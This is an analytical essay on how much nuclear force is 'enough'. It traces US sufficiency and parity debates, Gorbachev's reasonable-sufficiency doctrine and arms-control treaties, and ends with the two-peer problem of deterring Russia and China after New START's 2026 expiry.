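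Both standards failed the fourth condition, and sufficiency failed sooner. Congress wrote equality into law four months after Nixon signed the Interim Agreement. Assured destruction had lasted longer partly because nobody had to test it against a larger Soviet force. The United States was still ahead by nearly every measure when McNamara left office in February 1968.

### A bad strategy or a hard sell?

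Kissinger said in 1979 that the limits did not last because they were strategically wrong. A threat to destroy Soviet cities, he argued, does not protect allies. General Burchinal had said much the same in 1961. Good evidence supports this view. Nixon's officials worked on limited options because they thought the existing threats were not believable, and they did that work largely in secret and without pressure from voters.

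But the argument about allies does not justify the standard that replaced the limits. If equality had weakened the American guarantee, equal throw weight could not restore it. The remedy would have been either superiority, which the Pentagon had considered unattainable since the early 1960s, or stronger conventional forces in Europe. In Time's extract from his memoirs, Kissinger favors the second, arguing that at parity the democracies would have to build up their conventional strength. He could have kept a fixed limit on strategic missiles and spent the money on tanks and aircraft, as Admiral Burke's supporters had wanted twenty years earlier.

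That gap is the best evidence for the other explanation, that comparison persuades people more easily than adequacy. Voters could easily see that 2,358 is more than 1,710. To understand why the difference might not matter, they had to follow an argument about survival rates and the flat part of the curve, and then believe that Soviet leaders followed it too. After Kissinger asked what superiority was for, *Strategic superiority*, a reply on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, compared him to Pontius Pilate asking what truth was, and described superiority as the umbrella that had protected America and its allies from 1945 to 1968. That claim was partly true, and it was simpler than any answer Kissinger could give.

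Presidents acted on that difference. Ford, campaigning in 1976, was reluctant to anger the Pentagon over SALT or invite criticism from the Republican right, and his White House put off détente until after the election, according to the National Security Archive. The treaty Carter signed in 1979 met Jackson's demand for equal ceilings, but it still ran into trouble, and the Senate never voted on it. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* argued that the first agreement had only given the Soviet build-up a stamp of approval. Papers Past's *Kissinger* reports that by August 1979 senators and Carter's own officials were stressing the need to match Soviet programmes, and that the debate had moved from the treaty's terms to the American defence budget. Kissinger would support the treaty only if Congress first began funding more weapons.

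Comparing the two sides' forces was sometimes reasonable. If Soviet missiles had been as accurate as Nitze believed, their number and payload would have mattered for the survival of Minuteman, which any standard has to take into account. But people who compare totals rarely limit themselves to the comparisons that affect survival. Jackson's amendment was about totals, and a Soviet lead in launchers, however large, would not have threatened the submarines.

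Doubts about protecting allies explain why Washington added smaller attack options to its war plan, but not why it came to measure the size of its force against the Soviet total. The politics of comparison better explains that change.

### What the limits did hold

The limits did restrain the number of American long-range missile launchers. The United States had 1,710 in 1967 and the same number when Kissinger testified in 1979, although the Soviet Union had passed it in 1970 and kept building. Kissinger was one of the sharpest critics of the 1960s doctrine, but he too believed it had worked as a limit, because he blamed it for the lack of new launchers. He also blamed the Vietnam War, which took money from new weapons, and MIRV made extra launchers less necessary. Assured destruction was therefore one of several causes, but it gave officials a reason not to add launchers as the Soviet Union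 overtook them.

Sufficiency allowed an American president to sign an agreement that left Moscow with more missiles, which no later strategic arms treaty between the two countries did. The agreement did not limit warheads, and they multiplied on both sides.

Even the alarm about Minuteman led the United States to develop a new missile rather than build more silos. The MX was large and accurate and carried ten warheads, and the United States spent years looking for a way to base it where Soviet missiles could not destroy it. In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos, although the vulnerability of those silos had been the main argument for building it.

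## What did Gorbachev mean by reasonable sufficiency?

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. At the Communist Party Congress of February 1986, he called on all countries to lower their military strength, under strict controls, to the limits of "reasonable sufficiency". The phrase came to mean that Soviet forces should be large enough to defend the country but too small to attack anybody else. Like Nixon's criteria, it included no number, and Soviet civilians and generals spent the next few years arguing about what it required.

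CIA's *At Cold War's End*, a collection of declassified papers, includes an assessment that the Soviet debate was really about "How much is enough?" A 1987 Los Angeles Times article, *Can Soviets Accept 'Sufficient' Forces?*, compared Gorbachev's term with the earlier American one, which had implied that the United States could be safe without superiority or even strict parity. The article found no proof that he meant the same thing, but it gave reasons for hope, including that he had reportedly told Soviet military leaders at a closed meeting in 1985 that their spending would fall.

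### A force for retaliation

Andrei Kokoshin was one of the civilians who tried to define reasonable sufficiency. He worked at the Institute for US and Canadian Studies in Moscow, whose director, Georgy Arbatov, advised Gorbachev. In a January 1988 article, translated by the US government's JPRS (1988), Kokoshin argued that attack and defence had taken turns as the stronger form of war for two centuries. Nuclear weapons had strengthened attack so much that protection against them looked less and less possible. In conventional war the trend favoured defence, because infantry could now destroy tanks and aircraft with fairly cheap missiles. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war the two sides lost at least half their tanks and aircraft within days.

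Sufficiency meant different things for nuclear and conventional forces. No country could stop a large nuclear attack, so a sufficient nuclear force had to be able to survive one and do unacceptable damage in return. An army might well stop an invasion, so a sufficient army had to be able to repel an attack but not launch one.

For nuclear weapons, reasonable sufficiency meant something close to McNamara's assured destruction, but Soviet civilians used it to argue for cuts. If the Soviet Union could always retaliate, it did not have to match the United States missile for missile. In 1987 the Committee of Soviet Scientists, whose physicists and arms control specialists included Kokoshin, published a study of how far both countries could safely cut. The deepest cut it examined was 95 per cent, which would leave each country with about 600 warheads, each on its own small land-based missile.

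Putting only one warhead on each missile matters as much as the total number of warheads, because missiles with several warheads (MIRVs) make a surprise attack more advantageous. Suppose each country has 600 single-warhead missiles and one warhead has a 60 per cent chance of destroying a missile on the ground. An attacker who fires everything destroys 360 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 240. If each country put the same 600 warheads on 60 missiles, an attacker could fire 12 of them, destroy about 50 of the other side's and keep 48 in reserve.

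A force of 240 surviving warheads would have failed McNamara's test of 400 delivered megatons, though McNamara later thought far less would have been enough. Missile defence was a more serious problem, because a system that stopped nine warheads in ten would let only 24 through. Kokoshin's article therefore treats the ABM Treaty as a foundation of stability, and warns that Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, might one day stop retaliation by a force already weakened by a first strike.

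Neither government adopted the force the scientists had proposed. The START treaty, which the two countries signed in 1991, allowed each 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, ten times the scientists' number. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which worked with the Soviet committee on plans for deeper cuts, complained that START did nothing to steer either country away from developing new counterforce weapons.

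### The Berlin declaration

In May 1987 the leaders of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, met in Berlin and declared their military doctrine defensive. The United Nations' *Letter dated 29 May 1987 from the Permanent Representative* (1987) contains their official communiqué. *Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker* (Streletz, 1987) explained the doctrine's main promises to the East German leader: the alliance would never attack unless attacked, would never use nuclear weapons first, and had no territorial claims on anyone.

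The communiqué allowed two readings of sufficiency. According to the German text in the documents of the SED, East Germany's ruling party, the doctrine rested on keeping the military balance at the lowest possible level and on reducing forces to the level necessary for defence. Those who stressed the balance could argue that Soviet forces should shrink only if NATO's did, while those who stressed the needs of defence could argue that the Soviet Union should cut whatever it did not need, whether or not NATO followed.

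Soviet theorists also divided doctrine into a political side, which covered the purposes of war, and a military-technical side, which covered how to build and use the forces. A general could accept that the purpose was defensive without changing how the forces were built or used. The alliance's defence ministers discussed the military-technical side that November, according to a report in the University of Maryland Digital Archive.

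### Four ways to defend a country

Kokoshin and Valentin Larionov, a retired general, did try to work out what a defensive army would look like. In 1988 they described four postures, which Bellamy and Lahnstein (1990), in *The New Soviet Defensive Policy*, summarise. The last column below is an inference from the kind of force each posture needs:

| Posture | What the defender does | Could the same army invade a neighbour? |
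|---|---|---|
| Immediate counter-offensive | Answers an attack at once by attacking | Yes, the forces would look the same as offensive ones |
| Defence, then invasion | Wears the enemy down from prepared positions, then advances into enemy territory | Yes, though it would need time to switch |
| Counter-offensive up to the border | Destroys the invading force on the defender's own territory and stops there | Possibly, since it still needs strong mobile forces |
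| Purely defensive | Holds fortifications and strong points and makes only small local counter-attacks | No |

The model for defence followed by invasion was the battle of Kursk. In July 1943 Soviet commanders knew that the German army was about to attack a bulge in their front, so they built deep defences and let the German tank divisions wear themselves out against them. Then they counter-attacked, and by the autumn they had driven the Germans back to the Dnieper. In August 1987 Kokoshin and Larionov wrote about the battle as a guide to the new doctrine.

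Kokoshin argued that an exception in one period of warfare often becomes the rule in the next. The successful defence at Kursk was an exception, because attackers usually won in the Second World War. By this reasoning, the new anti-tank weapons might make successful defence normal. He also reminded Soviet officers that, out of contempt for defence, the army had neglected strategic defence before 1941 and placed its forward line almost exactly along the border, and that the Germans had then surrounded whole armies.

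Kursk has an obvious weakness as a model of restraint, however. *Soviet Defensive Tactics at Kursk, July 1943* stresses that Soviet commanders had planned the counter-offensive along with the defence. A NATO officer watching an army prepare to repeat Kursk would see hundreds of thousands of men with the tanks, fuel and bridging equipment needed to cross Germany.

Bellamy and Lahnstein reported that the Soviet authorities seemed to favour a counter-offensive that stops at the border. The Soviet example was Khalkhin Gol, a battle against Japan on the Mongolian frontier in August 1939. The Soviet commander, Georgy Zhukov, surrounded and destroyed a Japanese force without crossing the border that his government claimed.

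Bellamy and Lahnstein were not convinced. The border was in dispute, and Soviet aircraft bombed well beyond it. Zhukov had planned to trap the Japanese from the start, and he hid his preparations with fake radio messages about digging in. A Soviet academic history calls the battle an "offensive operation". About 65,000 Soviet and Mongolian troops faced 28,000 on the Japanese side, or 2.3 to 1. If a defender needs that much superiority to destroy an invader, it will also have enough troops to invade somebody else, and two neighbours cannot both have that superiority along the whole frontier. Only the purely defensive posture avoids the problem, but it could let an aggressor fail without losing much.

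### What the generals accepted

Dmitry Yazov, who became defence minister in May 1987, wrote in the party newspaper two months later that a defensive doctrine did not mean "that our actions would possess a passive character". Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, supported deep nuclear cuts, but he and Yazov thought the size of a sufficient Soviet force depended on the size of NATO's. A declassified American assessment published by the National Security Archive found that few Soviet military leaders had endorsed reasonable sufficiency, because they feared politicians would use it to cut their budgets and forces.

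In May 1988, a year after the Berlin declaration, Marshal Viktor Kulikov, who commanded the Warsaw Pact's forces, reported to its political committee that the danger of war in Europe was growing. He insisted on parity with NATO and wanted more airstrips, larger stocks of fuel and ammunition in Hungary and Bulgaria, and more attention to assault detachments, which are mainly offensive. Gorbachev's aide Georgy Shakhnazarov sharply criticized the report in a memo, *Comments from Georgy Shakhnazarov on Viktor Kulikov’s Report* (Shakhnazarov, 1988). He told Gorbachev that the military understood the defensive doctrine "in a highly bizarre way" and that a genuine rethinking had not even begun.

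Shakhnazarov argued that Soviet nuclear weapons already protected the country from direct attack, so it did not need additional conventional forces. He added that East European governments were spending twice as much per head on their armed forces as most NATO countries, although nearly all their economies were close to crisis. Gorbachev noted on the memo that Yazov had received instructions. Nobody knows what they were, and Yazov later denied that there had ever been a new doctrine.

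The generals had a better case than this episode suggests. A country that means to retaliate against cities needs roughly the same number of delivered warheads whatever the enemy builds, but an army that means to stop an invasion needs more men and weapons if the invader has more. Conventional sufficiency therefore depends on the other side's forces. Bluth, using new archival material, finds that Soviet military leaders thought the conventional balance was moving in the West's favour in the 1980s. Kulikov's demands for more of everything went far beyond that worry, but civilians who wanted unilateral limits still had to explain why NATO would not exploit those limits. Shakhnazarov answered that the West relied on nuclear deterrence and had no plan for an offensive conventional war.

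### The missile treaty

One of Gorbachev's most radical proposals, his January 1986 call to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, also came from the generals. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, found that Akhromeyev and a few officers had drafted it in secret in 1985. The plan would have removed the American missiles in Europe and left the Soviet Union with the larger army. According to one of the General Staff's experts, Akhromeyev reasoned that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could make full use of its conventional advantage. Gorbachev took the plan seriously, and his spokesman later said it let him "trap" the military into supporting deep cuts of every kind.

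The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 was the part of the plan that survived. It abolished land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Savranskaya and Blanton give the number that each country destroyed:

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range missiles | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

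The treaty was a good bargain for the Soviet Union by the standard of sufficiency, although it was a defeat by the standard of equal numbers, which Soviet negotiators had traditionally insisted on. The American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Gorbachev called them "a gun pressed to our temple". Removing them made the Soviet Union safer, and the missiles it gave up in return were not needed for retaliation against the United States.

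Gorbachev got the treaty by leaving the military out. In April 1987 George Shultz, the American secretary of state, insisted that the treaty cover the new Oka missile, which the Soviet army had tested only to 400 kilometres. Gorbachev agreed at a meeting to which he had not invited Akhromeyev. Akhromeyev joined later that day, after the talks had moved on to other weapons, and the newspapers made it look as if he had approved the concession. Yazov's predecessor, Sergei Sokolov, called it a "state crime". The next month a young West German landed a light aircraft in central Moscow, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss Sokolov. Under the treaty, the army had to destroy 239 Okas.

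Soviet papers show that the American demand was more reasonable than the generals claimed. An improved version of the Oka could fly up to 600 kilometres, and the officials who prepared the treaty data suggested not telling the Americans about it.

### The speech in New York

On 3 November 1988 Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that he wanted to cut the army without waiting for NATO. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded the conversation in his diary (*Anatoly Chernyaev Diary*, 1988). "The military doctrine we announced differs from what we are actually doing," Gorbachev said. He pointed to the armoured forces in East Germany and asked how anyone could believe that the doctrine was defensive while they were there. He did not say how large the cuts would be.

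Gorbachev announced the cuts at the United Nations on 7 December. The armed forces would shrink by 500,000 people within two years, according to the extract in *Gorbachev ends the Cold War*. This was about a tenth of the total. *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) lists the weapons to be cut as 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft. About half of the tanks were in Eastern Europe and the rest in the western Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that six tank divisions and 50,000 men would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

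The true cut in manpower was larger. Gorbachev told the Politburo later that month that it came to 600,000, but that 100,000 of them were construction troops, whom foreign critics would refuse to count as soldiers (*Minutes of the Meeting of the Politburo of the Central Committee*, 1988, University of Maryland Digital Archive).

At the same meeting the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accused the Defence Ministry of watering down the speech. Gorbachev had promised the remaining forces in Eastern Europe an "unequivocally defensive" structure, and the ministry's draft said "more defensive". A division that gives up some of its tanks is more defensive, but it may still be able to attack. Yazov replied that he would remove the tank regiments from the tank divisions staying in Germany and keep their motorised infantry, and that he saw no need to reveal the whole structure.

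American intelligence concluded that the withdrawals were real and would reduce the combat strength of Soviet forces in Eastern Europe, according to an assessment on the website of RRCHNM, an American history centre. But the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* shows that Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still be larger than NATO's. The Soviet Union had made a good start towards an army that was unable to attack, but it was still far from having one.

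The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in November 1990, went much further. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 other armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Soviet Union could keep 13,150 of the Warsaw Pact's tanks. The treaty concentrated on weapons that an army needs for a surprise offensive, as the Soviet civilians had wanted. But it set equal ceilings for the two alliances, so diplomats still used parity to settle the size of a sufficient army. It was an odd kind of parity, because by then communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe and the Warsaw Pact was dissolving.

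### Did the doctrine cause the cuts?

Historians can follow Gorbachev's reasoning closely through diaries and Politburo records, though the General Staff's archives remain closed. The order of events in these records suggests that the doctrine alone changed little. The Warsaw Pact adopted it in May 1987, and 18 months later Gorbachev admitted that the armed forces were not following it. The underlying ideas also predated his leadership. General Staff studies of 1968 and 1972 had found that an army could not advance even 50 kilometres a day across a nuclear battlefield, though Soviet plans assumed 150, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation. Soviet planners had known for more than a decade that they could not win a nuclear war in Europe, yet the arsenal had kept growing.

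Money is the most obvious cause. Gorbachev told the Politburo that the country was spending more than twice as much as the United States on the military, and that its plans let military spending grow twice as fast as national income. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, said that without the cuts the next five-year plan would fail and nobody's standard of living would rise. In December Gorbachev explained why the party could not be told this. "We will still keep it a secret, speaking frankly," he said, because people who knew the real figures would demand that he cut military spending by three-quarters. The doctrine publicly justified cuts that the leadership thought it had to make anyway.

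*Nuclear Arms Reduction*, from Russia's Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, gives the doctrine more credit, arguing that accepting reasonable sufficiency created the conditions for drastic nuclear reductions. This is partly right, because the doctrine made the cuts harder to reverse or dilute, though it did little to start them. Economic pressure explains why Gorbachev wanted a smaller army, but it had weighed on earlier leaders too, and it does not explain why he thought a smaller army would be safe. He believed nobody would attack the Soviet Union, and sufficiency gave him a way to tell the marshals so. Once he had promised sufficiency in public, Shevardnadze could also quote the promise against the Defence Ministry.

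Gorbachev also had a freedom that Nixon and Carter lacked. He could dismiss a defence minister, keep the numbers from the Politburo until he had decided, and sign an unequal treaty without worrying about an opponent like Senator Jackson. As Soviet politics became more open, the familiar objections appeared. Deputies in the new parliament attacked Shevardnadze over the Oka missile, and he blamed Akhromeyev. Chernyaev had advised Gorbachev to find housing for the officers who would lose their posts, but the government never fully did so. Savranskaya and Blanton link the officers' anger to the failed coup of August 1991, which Yazov helped lead.

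The Soviet Union collapsed that December. Russia inherited its nuclear weapons and a much weaker army, and in 1993 it dropped the promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Shakhnazarov had argued that nuclear weapons made a large army unnecessary. With the large army gone, Russian planners expected to rely on nuclear weapons for some of the tasks it had performed.

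## How much is enough against both Russia and China?

After the Soviet collapse, American analysts began to ask how far the US arsenal could shrink. Over the next twenty years their answers ranged from a few hundred warheads to about 5,000. Most analysts sized the force against Russia alone, because China had so few weapons that an arsenal large enough for Russia would also be enough for China. China is now expanding its arsenal quickly, and officials in Washington disagree about whether deterring two large nuclear powers takes more warheads than deterring one.

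### Smaller numbers

Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) made one of the most carefully argued cases for a small arsenal. *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals* proposed that each superpower keep 2,000 warheads, when each had about 20,000 of all kinds. The three Princeton scholars called this finite deterrence, the Navy's old term. Each country would have 500 land-based missiles and 500 submarine missiles with one warhead apiece, and 200 bombers carrying 1,000 warheads between them. Every warhead would have a yield of 100 kilotons, so each arsenal would total about 400 equivalent megatons, the amount McNamara had wanted to deliver.

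They expected about half the warheads to survive a first strike. That leaves roughly 200 equivalent megatons, which fails McNamara's test even if every surviving weapon works. They thought that amount was ample because they estimated that 50 equivalent megatons would destroy half of the Soviet Union's urban area by blast and fire.

By that reasoning 500 warheads would have been enough, since half of them would supply the 50 equivalent megatons. Feiveson and colleagues wanted more for stability. In a force of 2,000, survival depended mainly on how many submarines were at sea and how many bombers were on alert, and hardly at all on how many warheads the attacker used. They feared that in a much smaller force it would matter again who struck first or who had the better conventional forces.

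They admitted that their cuts would leave the American command system vulnerable. Its designers believed that, even after an expensive upgrade, it could withstand an attack by "a few hundred" warheads at best, so a Soviet force of 2,000 might still prevent the order to retaliate from getting through.

They also answered the old objection that a smaller arsenal would leave allies unprotected. They argued that ever since the Soviet Union secured its own second-strike capability in the early 1970s, Europe's protection had depended on whether Moscow thought Washington might risk nuclear war, and that 2,000 warheads could sustain that fear as well as 10,000. They quoted McGeorge Bundy, who wrote in the late 1960s that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history".

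Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1990 that 1,000 warheads would be "a very stable deterrent", according to Brookings. In the early 1990s Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, co-wrote a report for Strategic Command, SAC's successor, that called for 5,000, give or take 20 per cent. In 1995 the National Security Council proposed a strategic stockpile of 2,500, and the Joint Chiefs rejected it.

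Brown and Reed had both run large parts of the Pentagon, yet they differed by a factor of five on how much was enough against the same enemy, probably because they had different targets in mind. The 2001 simulations by McKinzie and colleagues used fewer than 200 warheads against Russian cities but about 1,300 against Russia's nuclear forces. McKinzie and colleagues added that with about 1,500 warheads, the United States could no longer attack Russia's nuclear forces, conventional army, leadership bunkers and war industry all at once. They recommended that the United States cut its strategic arsenal to a few hundred survivable warheads without waiting for a treaty, and challenge Russia to do the same.

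The official number came down more slowly. The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers in all, according to the Quincy Institute. In June 2013 the Obama administration finished a review that found the United States could cut its deployed warheads by up to a third and still protect itself and its allies. A one-third cut would have left a little over 1,000, close to Brown's figure. Obama wanted to make the cut together with Russia, but Russia was not interested, so the United States kept about 500 warheads that its review had found it could do without.

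### A second large arsenal

China had a few hundred warheads in 2001. It has doubled its operational arsenal in five years to about 600 and could have as many as 1,500 by 2035, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Revamps Nuclear Strategy as China, Russia and North Korea Expand Arsenals*. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first but gave little explanation for the build-up, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025).

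McNamara's method suggests one possible reason for China to want more than 600 warheads. McKinzie and colleagues estimated that 124 delivered warheads of 475 kilotons each would threaten a quarter of the American population. If one Chinese warhead in five survived an American first strike and reached its target, an arsenal of 600 would deliver 120, and one of 1,500 would deliver 300. A Chinese planner who wanted assured destruction and worried about American missile defences could reasonably have found 600 too few.

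The two-peer problem, as American officials call it, is how large US forces must be when Russia and China both have large nuclear arsenals. In March 2026 Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official in charge of nuclear deterrence policy, called it "the central, organizing challenge for our defense strategy today" in a statement to Congress. The statement is reprinted in *Documentation 6.2* (2026) from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), the think tank that Keith Payne helped to found. According to Liang's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (2026), Kadlec wanted forces that could deter both countries even if the United States was already fighting a large conventional war against one of them. The usual example is a war over Taiwan that tempts Russia to attack in Europe while American forces are busy.

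McNamara's Defense Department memorandum of November 1965 required the United States to be able to destroy "any single aggressor or combination of aggressors", and stated that the missile force could already do this to the Soviet Union and China simultaneously. This was easy to claim because China had no missile that could reach the United States, and McNamara expected no significant Chinese threat to the American mainland before 1975 at the earliest. The Joint Staff had also accepted a much lower standard of destruction against China.

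### Counting people

McKinzie and colleagues applied McNamara's test of a quarter of the population to both Russia and China. They drew non-overlapping circles with a radius of nine kilometres around the most crowded places and counted how many it took to enclose a quarter of each country's 1999 population. Each circle represents one delivered 475-kiloton warhead under their mass-fire model. The test required 51 warheads against Russia and 368 against China, or 419 in total.

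A president with 368 warheads could threaten either country in full, and would therefore need only 51 more to threaten both at once.

Most of the total comes from defining the threat as a share of the population. A quarter of China's population was 320 million people, and a quarter of Russia's was 38 million. The average Chinese circle held about 870,000 people, so killing 38 million people in China would take at most 44 warheads. If the threat were 38 million deaths in each country, 95 warheads would be enough for both. McNamara used a share because he wanted to be able to destroy a country as a functioning society. But it is hard to imagine a Chinese government that would accept the loss of its 44 most crowded urban areas and be deterred only by the loss of 368.

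The number of warheads needed also depends on their size. In 2001 the United States owned only about 400 of the 475-kiloton type, too few to deliver 419, and most of its submarine warheads are much smaller. Feiveson and colleagues estimated that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys about 50 square kilometres, a fifth of the area of one of the circles, so covering all 419 circles would take about 2,100 of these warheads. Planners could use fewer by aiming at the densest part of each circle, but threatening a quarter of China's population might still take more warheads than the United States has deployed.

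The lower standard of 38 million people in each country would take fewer than 500 small warheads, even if they had to cover every circle completely. If only 31 per cent of the force arrived, as in the pessimistic illustration for McNamara's missiles, the United States would need about 1,500 deployed warheads, roughly the number it has now. But this calculation combines pessimistic assumptions about warhead size, coverage and the share of the force that arrives, a practice Kaysen objected to in 1963.

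### Counting missiles

Planners who target the enemy's weapons have a list of targets that can change, unlike a list of cities. Silos already on the list can also become harder to destroy, as Leitenberg explained in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (1985). A warhead that can destroy a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch may be useless against it once the enemy has strengthened it to withstand 2,000.

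If China builds 300 silos and American planners aim two warheads at each, they will need 600 warheads. Adding the 1,300 that McKinzie and colleagues assigned to Russia's nuclear forces brings the total to 1,900. The United States has about 1,660 deployed strategic warheads, which is above the New START limit because the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead. Russia has retired many launchers since 2001, so the 1,300 is probably too high today. But every 100 new silos in either country would add 200 warheads to the American requirement.

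The number of warheads the United States would need depends partly on how China distributes its own warheads among its missiles. If China put 1,500 warheads on 150 missiles, American planners could hit all 150 silos with 300 warheads, at two per silo. If it put them on 1,500 single-warhead missiles, the Americans would need 3,000.

The table compares the two ways of counting. The first two rows are delivered 475-kiloton warheads, and the last is warheads assigned to targets.

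| What the United States wants to threaten | Russia | China | Enough for either | Enough for both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the population | 51 | 368 | 368 | 419 |
| 38 million people in each country | 51 | at most 44 | 51 | at most 95 |
| Nuclear forces, if China has 300 silos | 1,300 | 600 | 1,300 | 1,900 |

### Does the second country add to the requirement?

The simplest argument against a larger force is that the same weapons deter both governments. A submarine at sea can fire at Russia or at China, so the leaders of each have to assume it might fire at them. The United States would need separate weapons for each only if it had to retaliate against both, and on the city measure that would take at most 51 more warheads.

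China's new missiles add little to the threat that Russia poses to an American second strike. Russia alone can already aim two warheads at each of the 450 American Minuteman silos, which takes 900 warheads. Neither country is known to be able to find American submarines at sea.

If the United States plans to strike military targets, adding a second country requires hundreds more warheads. The dispute over two peers is therefore largely about whether the United States should plan to destroy enemy missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) blames the damage limitation requirement for driving up American and Russian arsenals for decades. If the Pentagon dropped the requirement, the association argues, there would be "no plausible rationale" for adding weapons in response to Russian or Chinese growth. That is slightly too strong, because planners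 could still want more warheads to strike armies, bunkers and factories. But the argument holds for silos, because the United States would not need to hit them to retaliate against cities.

Damage limitation has also become harder. Suppose an American first strike destroyed 90 per cent of the enemy's warheads and all the remaining warheads reached their targets. Of 1,550 Russian warheads, 155 would be left, more than the 124 that would threaten a quarter of Americans. Of China's 600, 60 would be left, which could still threaten more than 30 million people. If China had 1,500, 150 would be left, and the United States would be in the same position as it is with Russia.

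Feiveson and colleagues made a similar point in 1985. They estimated that a superpower would have to cut the other's arsenal a hundredfold to escape the threat, but could destroy no more than about half of it in a crisis. More American warheads would not help much, because the missiles most likely to survive are on submarines and mobile launchers.

The Pentagon seems to be starting to accept this view. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, its head of policy, said that because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". Liang (2026) noted in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* that earlier administrations had refused to acknowledge that China could hold the United States at risk in this way.

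### The case for a larger force

In an October 2023 report, all twelve members of a bipartisan commission on strategic posture, appointed by Congress, agreed that the planned American force had been designed for one nuclear peer and would not be enough for two. They wanted the United States to prepare to put more warheads on its existing missiles and to buy more bombers and submarines, but they did not say how many warheads would be enough.

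Some members have since disagreed about what to do first. Matthew Kroenig wants to act at once. In *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration* (2025), he and Rosenstein call for more deployed warheads and new regional weapons because they think existing forces cannot deter China and Russia at the same time. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, told the Senate in February 2026 that facing the Chinese build-up and "a rapid Russian upload campaign" together would harm the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. She favoured keeping to the old limits with Russia for the time being.

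Uploading means putting more warheads on missiles that already have room for them. Minuteman III missiles went from three warheads to one, partly to meet the New START limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Restoring the other two on each of the 400 deployed missiles would add 800 warheads without new missiles. A speaker in *Proceedings August 2025* (2026), also published by NIPP, calls uploading the timely and cheap way to strengthen deterrence, and judges that the present force probably cannot cover all the Russian and Chinese targets that matter.

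That may be true of the targets, but the speed of uploading is a weaker argument than it looks, because Russia can upload too, and Gottemoeller warned senators that it could do so faster than the United States. An uploading race would not add Russian silos, so it would not increase the military requirement. It would matter mainly to people who judge the American force by comparing its total with Russia's.

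Payne and other critics of city targeting reject the count of 419 altogether, because they would threaten the leaders' armed forces and means of control instead of cities. The NIPP speaker cites China's new underground facilities as one reason the American force is probably too small.

McKinzie and colleagues pointed out that the moral part of this criticism has an odd implication. If threatening armed forces is more moral than threatening cities, China ought to have expanded its arsenal from a few hundred warheads to a few thousand to gain "the high moral ground". Feiveson and colleagues gave a different answer to the criticism: a small arsenal does not have to be aimed at cities. The president could use some of their 1,000 surviving warheads against bases and ports. They doubted that this would spare many people, because a few hundred explosions on military targets in Central Europe would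 kill millions. But someone who objects to targeting cities could still accept a force of that size.

The Trump administration's standard is of little help in deciding how many weapons are enough. Its 2026 National Defense Strategy promised that the United States would never be "left vulnerable to nuclear blackmail", according to CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*. This is close to Nixon's 1971 definition of sufficiency as enough force to prevent coercion. In *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency* (2026), an essay on facing two adversaries at once, Air Force bomber pilot Joseph Lyons argues for moving past the term "sufficiency".

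Reif, in *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*, thinks nobody can yet tell whether the present force is sufficient, because the answer depends on China's plans, on Russian and Chinese doctrine and on what the United States wants its weapons to do. He would pursue arms control now. He argues that a build-up would give the United States no leverage in bargaining with Moscow and Beijing in the near term, though its supporters often hope it would.

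### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has limited American and Russian strategic weapons since. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). The offer did not include inspections, which was a drawback because the American government had concluded that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*.

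The administration's main reason for letting the treaty lapse was China. The day before it expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was now impossible without China, as Kimball reported in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (2026). China's ambassador for disarmament refused to join and said the United States and Russia should cut first. His position has some basis, since Strategic Command counts 2,600 Russian strategic warheads and up to 2,000 for regional use, and China's 600 are about an eighth of that total. But the argument will be harder to make if China reaches 1,500, nearly as many as New START let the United States and Russia each deploy.

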